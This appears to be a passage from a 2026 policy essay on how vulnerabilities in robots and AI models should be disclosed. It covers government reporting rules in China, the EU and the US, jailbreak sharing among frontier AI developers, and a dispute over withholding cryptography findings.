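An embargo can fail even when every recipient follows the rules. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Kim posted a better patch publicly but told only a closed group how serious the problem was. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how an outsider noticed the patch, worked out what it meant and said so publicly. Choosing the recipients carefully couldn't have prevented this, because the outsider learned of the problem from the patch itself.

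Two weeks is too short to fix most robot firmware, but robot makers could apply the same limit to the last stage of the embargo. The vendor would have the attack method while writing the fix, and integrators would receive notice only when the fix was nearly ready. Operators who could reduce the danger earlier would still need a warning sooner.

### When governments must be told

The law may require that details also go to a recipient the finder did not choose. China, the European Union and the United States have taken different approaches to this.

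| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies and security researchers | Manufacturers of connected products | Companies that choose to take part |
| What they report | Vulnerabilities they identify | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Vulnerabilities for checking and repair |
| When | Within 48 hours | A first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | No deadline in the order |
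| Who receives it | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | A clearinghouse run by the Treasury with other agencies |

Claims Journal describes the Chinese duty, which comes from a 2021 law. FDD adds that, in return for financial benefits, many Chinese companies also reportedly submit flaws to a database run by a group under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

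Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid robot, is a Chinese company, so anyone who reports a G1 flaw to it should assume that a government ministry may know about the flaw two days later. Staying silent wouldn't help much, since only Unitree can issue official firmware. The finder could start with a description and a video, and send working code only if Unitree's engineers can't reproduce the attack. If operators can protect themselves, the finder could also prepare a warning for them before contacting the company.

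In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and also cover products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send two initial notices, then a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. It must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do. A flaw known only to its finder and the vendor doesn't trigger these duties.

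This threshold is sensible because secrecy does little for owners once attackers are using a flaw. Dozens of security experts nevertheless objected to a draft of the law in 2023. They feared that it would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or use. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing sensitive details in exceptional cases.

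The US system is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse now known as Gold Eagle, with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Gold Eagle is supposed to check reports, stop companies from duplicating searches, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse had begun accepting reports. Anthropic has promised to take part.

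In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris objects that a central collection of unpatched flaws is an obvious target: "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" A government agency isn't automatically a safe place for secrets, either. She cites a case in which CISA left access keys for its cloud systems in a public code repository for six months.

The collection could grow quickly, because finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. Moussouris notes that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid bugs Anthropic had reported were patched. Several private efforts to coordinate repairs started around the same time as Gold Eagle. If a finder sends the same method to all of them, it could leak from any of them.

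The NSA can help judge how serious a flaw is, but its involvement adds another risk because it also gathers foreign intelligence, and the order doesn't bar it from using submitted flaws for that purpose. Gold Eagle could reduce both risks by storing only the product's name, the flaw's severity and a vendor contact. Staff could request the attack method when they needed to check a flaw, then delete it. FLARE-AI already passes on reports without keeping copies.

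### Sharing between AI developers

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These companies do well on the test for recipients because each can retrain its model or add a classifier, and each usually needs the exact prompt to check whether its own model is vulnerable. With only six members and a 1% chance of a leak at each, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%.

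Misuse is harder to rule out because the members compete. A company could use a competitor's jailbreak to win over a customer or alarm an official without publishing the prompt. The agreement would be more trustworthy if members had to notify the affected developer before telling anyone else, except where people were in immediate danger. Figures on how often members share, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave request, would also help outsiders judge whether the agreement works.

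The Forum's agreement covers the companies that build the models, so a robot maker that rents a model may hear of a jailbreak only if the developer passes the warning on. The maker wouldn't need to see the prompt in order to remove a dangerous command from the model's list. A developer could therefore warn its robotics customers whenever it receives a jailbreak that might affect them, and share the prompts only with companies that have to retrain a model.

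### Weaknesses in cryptography

A dispute over cryptography has raised the same questions on a larger scale. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

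On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but the statement did not announce a pause.

There is a strong case for telling the NSA, which has relevant expertise and can help protect government systems, but a much weaker case for telling only the NSA. Banks, software companies and standards bodies would have to replace a weak method in their own products, so they would need enough information to know what to replace. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American systems might help it read another country's messages.

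Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Recent events support her. Google DeepMind announced in November that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA, a widely used encryption method. At least three companies were therefore making progress in this field at about the same time. If two of them paused, the third or a foreign laboratory could still find the same weaknesses.

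Even a small group would struggle to keep a secret for as long as a cryptographic repair can take. If 20 people each had a 1% chance of leaking every 90 days, the chance of at least one leak in two years would be about 80%. The companies could still withhold working attacks for now. They could tell the organisations responsible for affected products which methods to replace, and release the full details once most have done so or on a date that an independent reviewer can move.

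Robot makers have a stake in this because many robots depend on digital signatures to check that a firmware update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge the signature could send malicious software through the same system that delivers repairs. A robot maker given an early warning could prepare a new signing method without knowing how to break the old one.

### What each position would send

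Supporters of all four positions accept that whoever repairs a flaw must eventually learn how it works. They disagree mainly about how soon everyone else should learn of it, and in how much detail. The table gives the usual approach under each position for a flaw that attackers aren't yet using.

| Recipient | Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Prompt full publication | Operators first | Withholding the method |
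|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The method for its part of the flaw, at once | Everything, on publication | The method for its part, at once | The method for its part, under strict terms |
| Robot maker | The full method, at once | Everything, on publication | The full method, with a request for interim precautions | The full method, under strict terms |
| Integrator | Private notice if it has to help install the fix | Everything, on publication | A warning and precautions before the public | A warning and precautions |
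| Operator | An advisory with the fix or at the deadline | Everything, on publication | A warning and precautions as early as possible | A warning and precautions |
| Safety regulator | Evidence of danger if the vendor stalls | Everything, on publication | Evidence of danger at an early stage | Evidence, with a demonstration if needed |
| Security agency | The method if it coordinates the repair | Everything, on publication | Enough to write and distribute an advisory | Enough to judge the danger |
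| Outside researcher | Technical details after the fix or deadline | Everything, on publication | The method after operators have had time to act | The method only after vetting |
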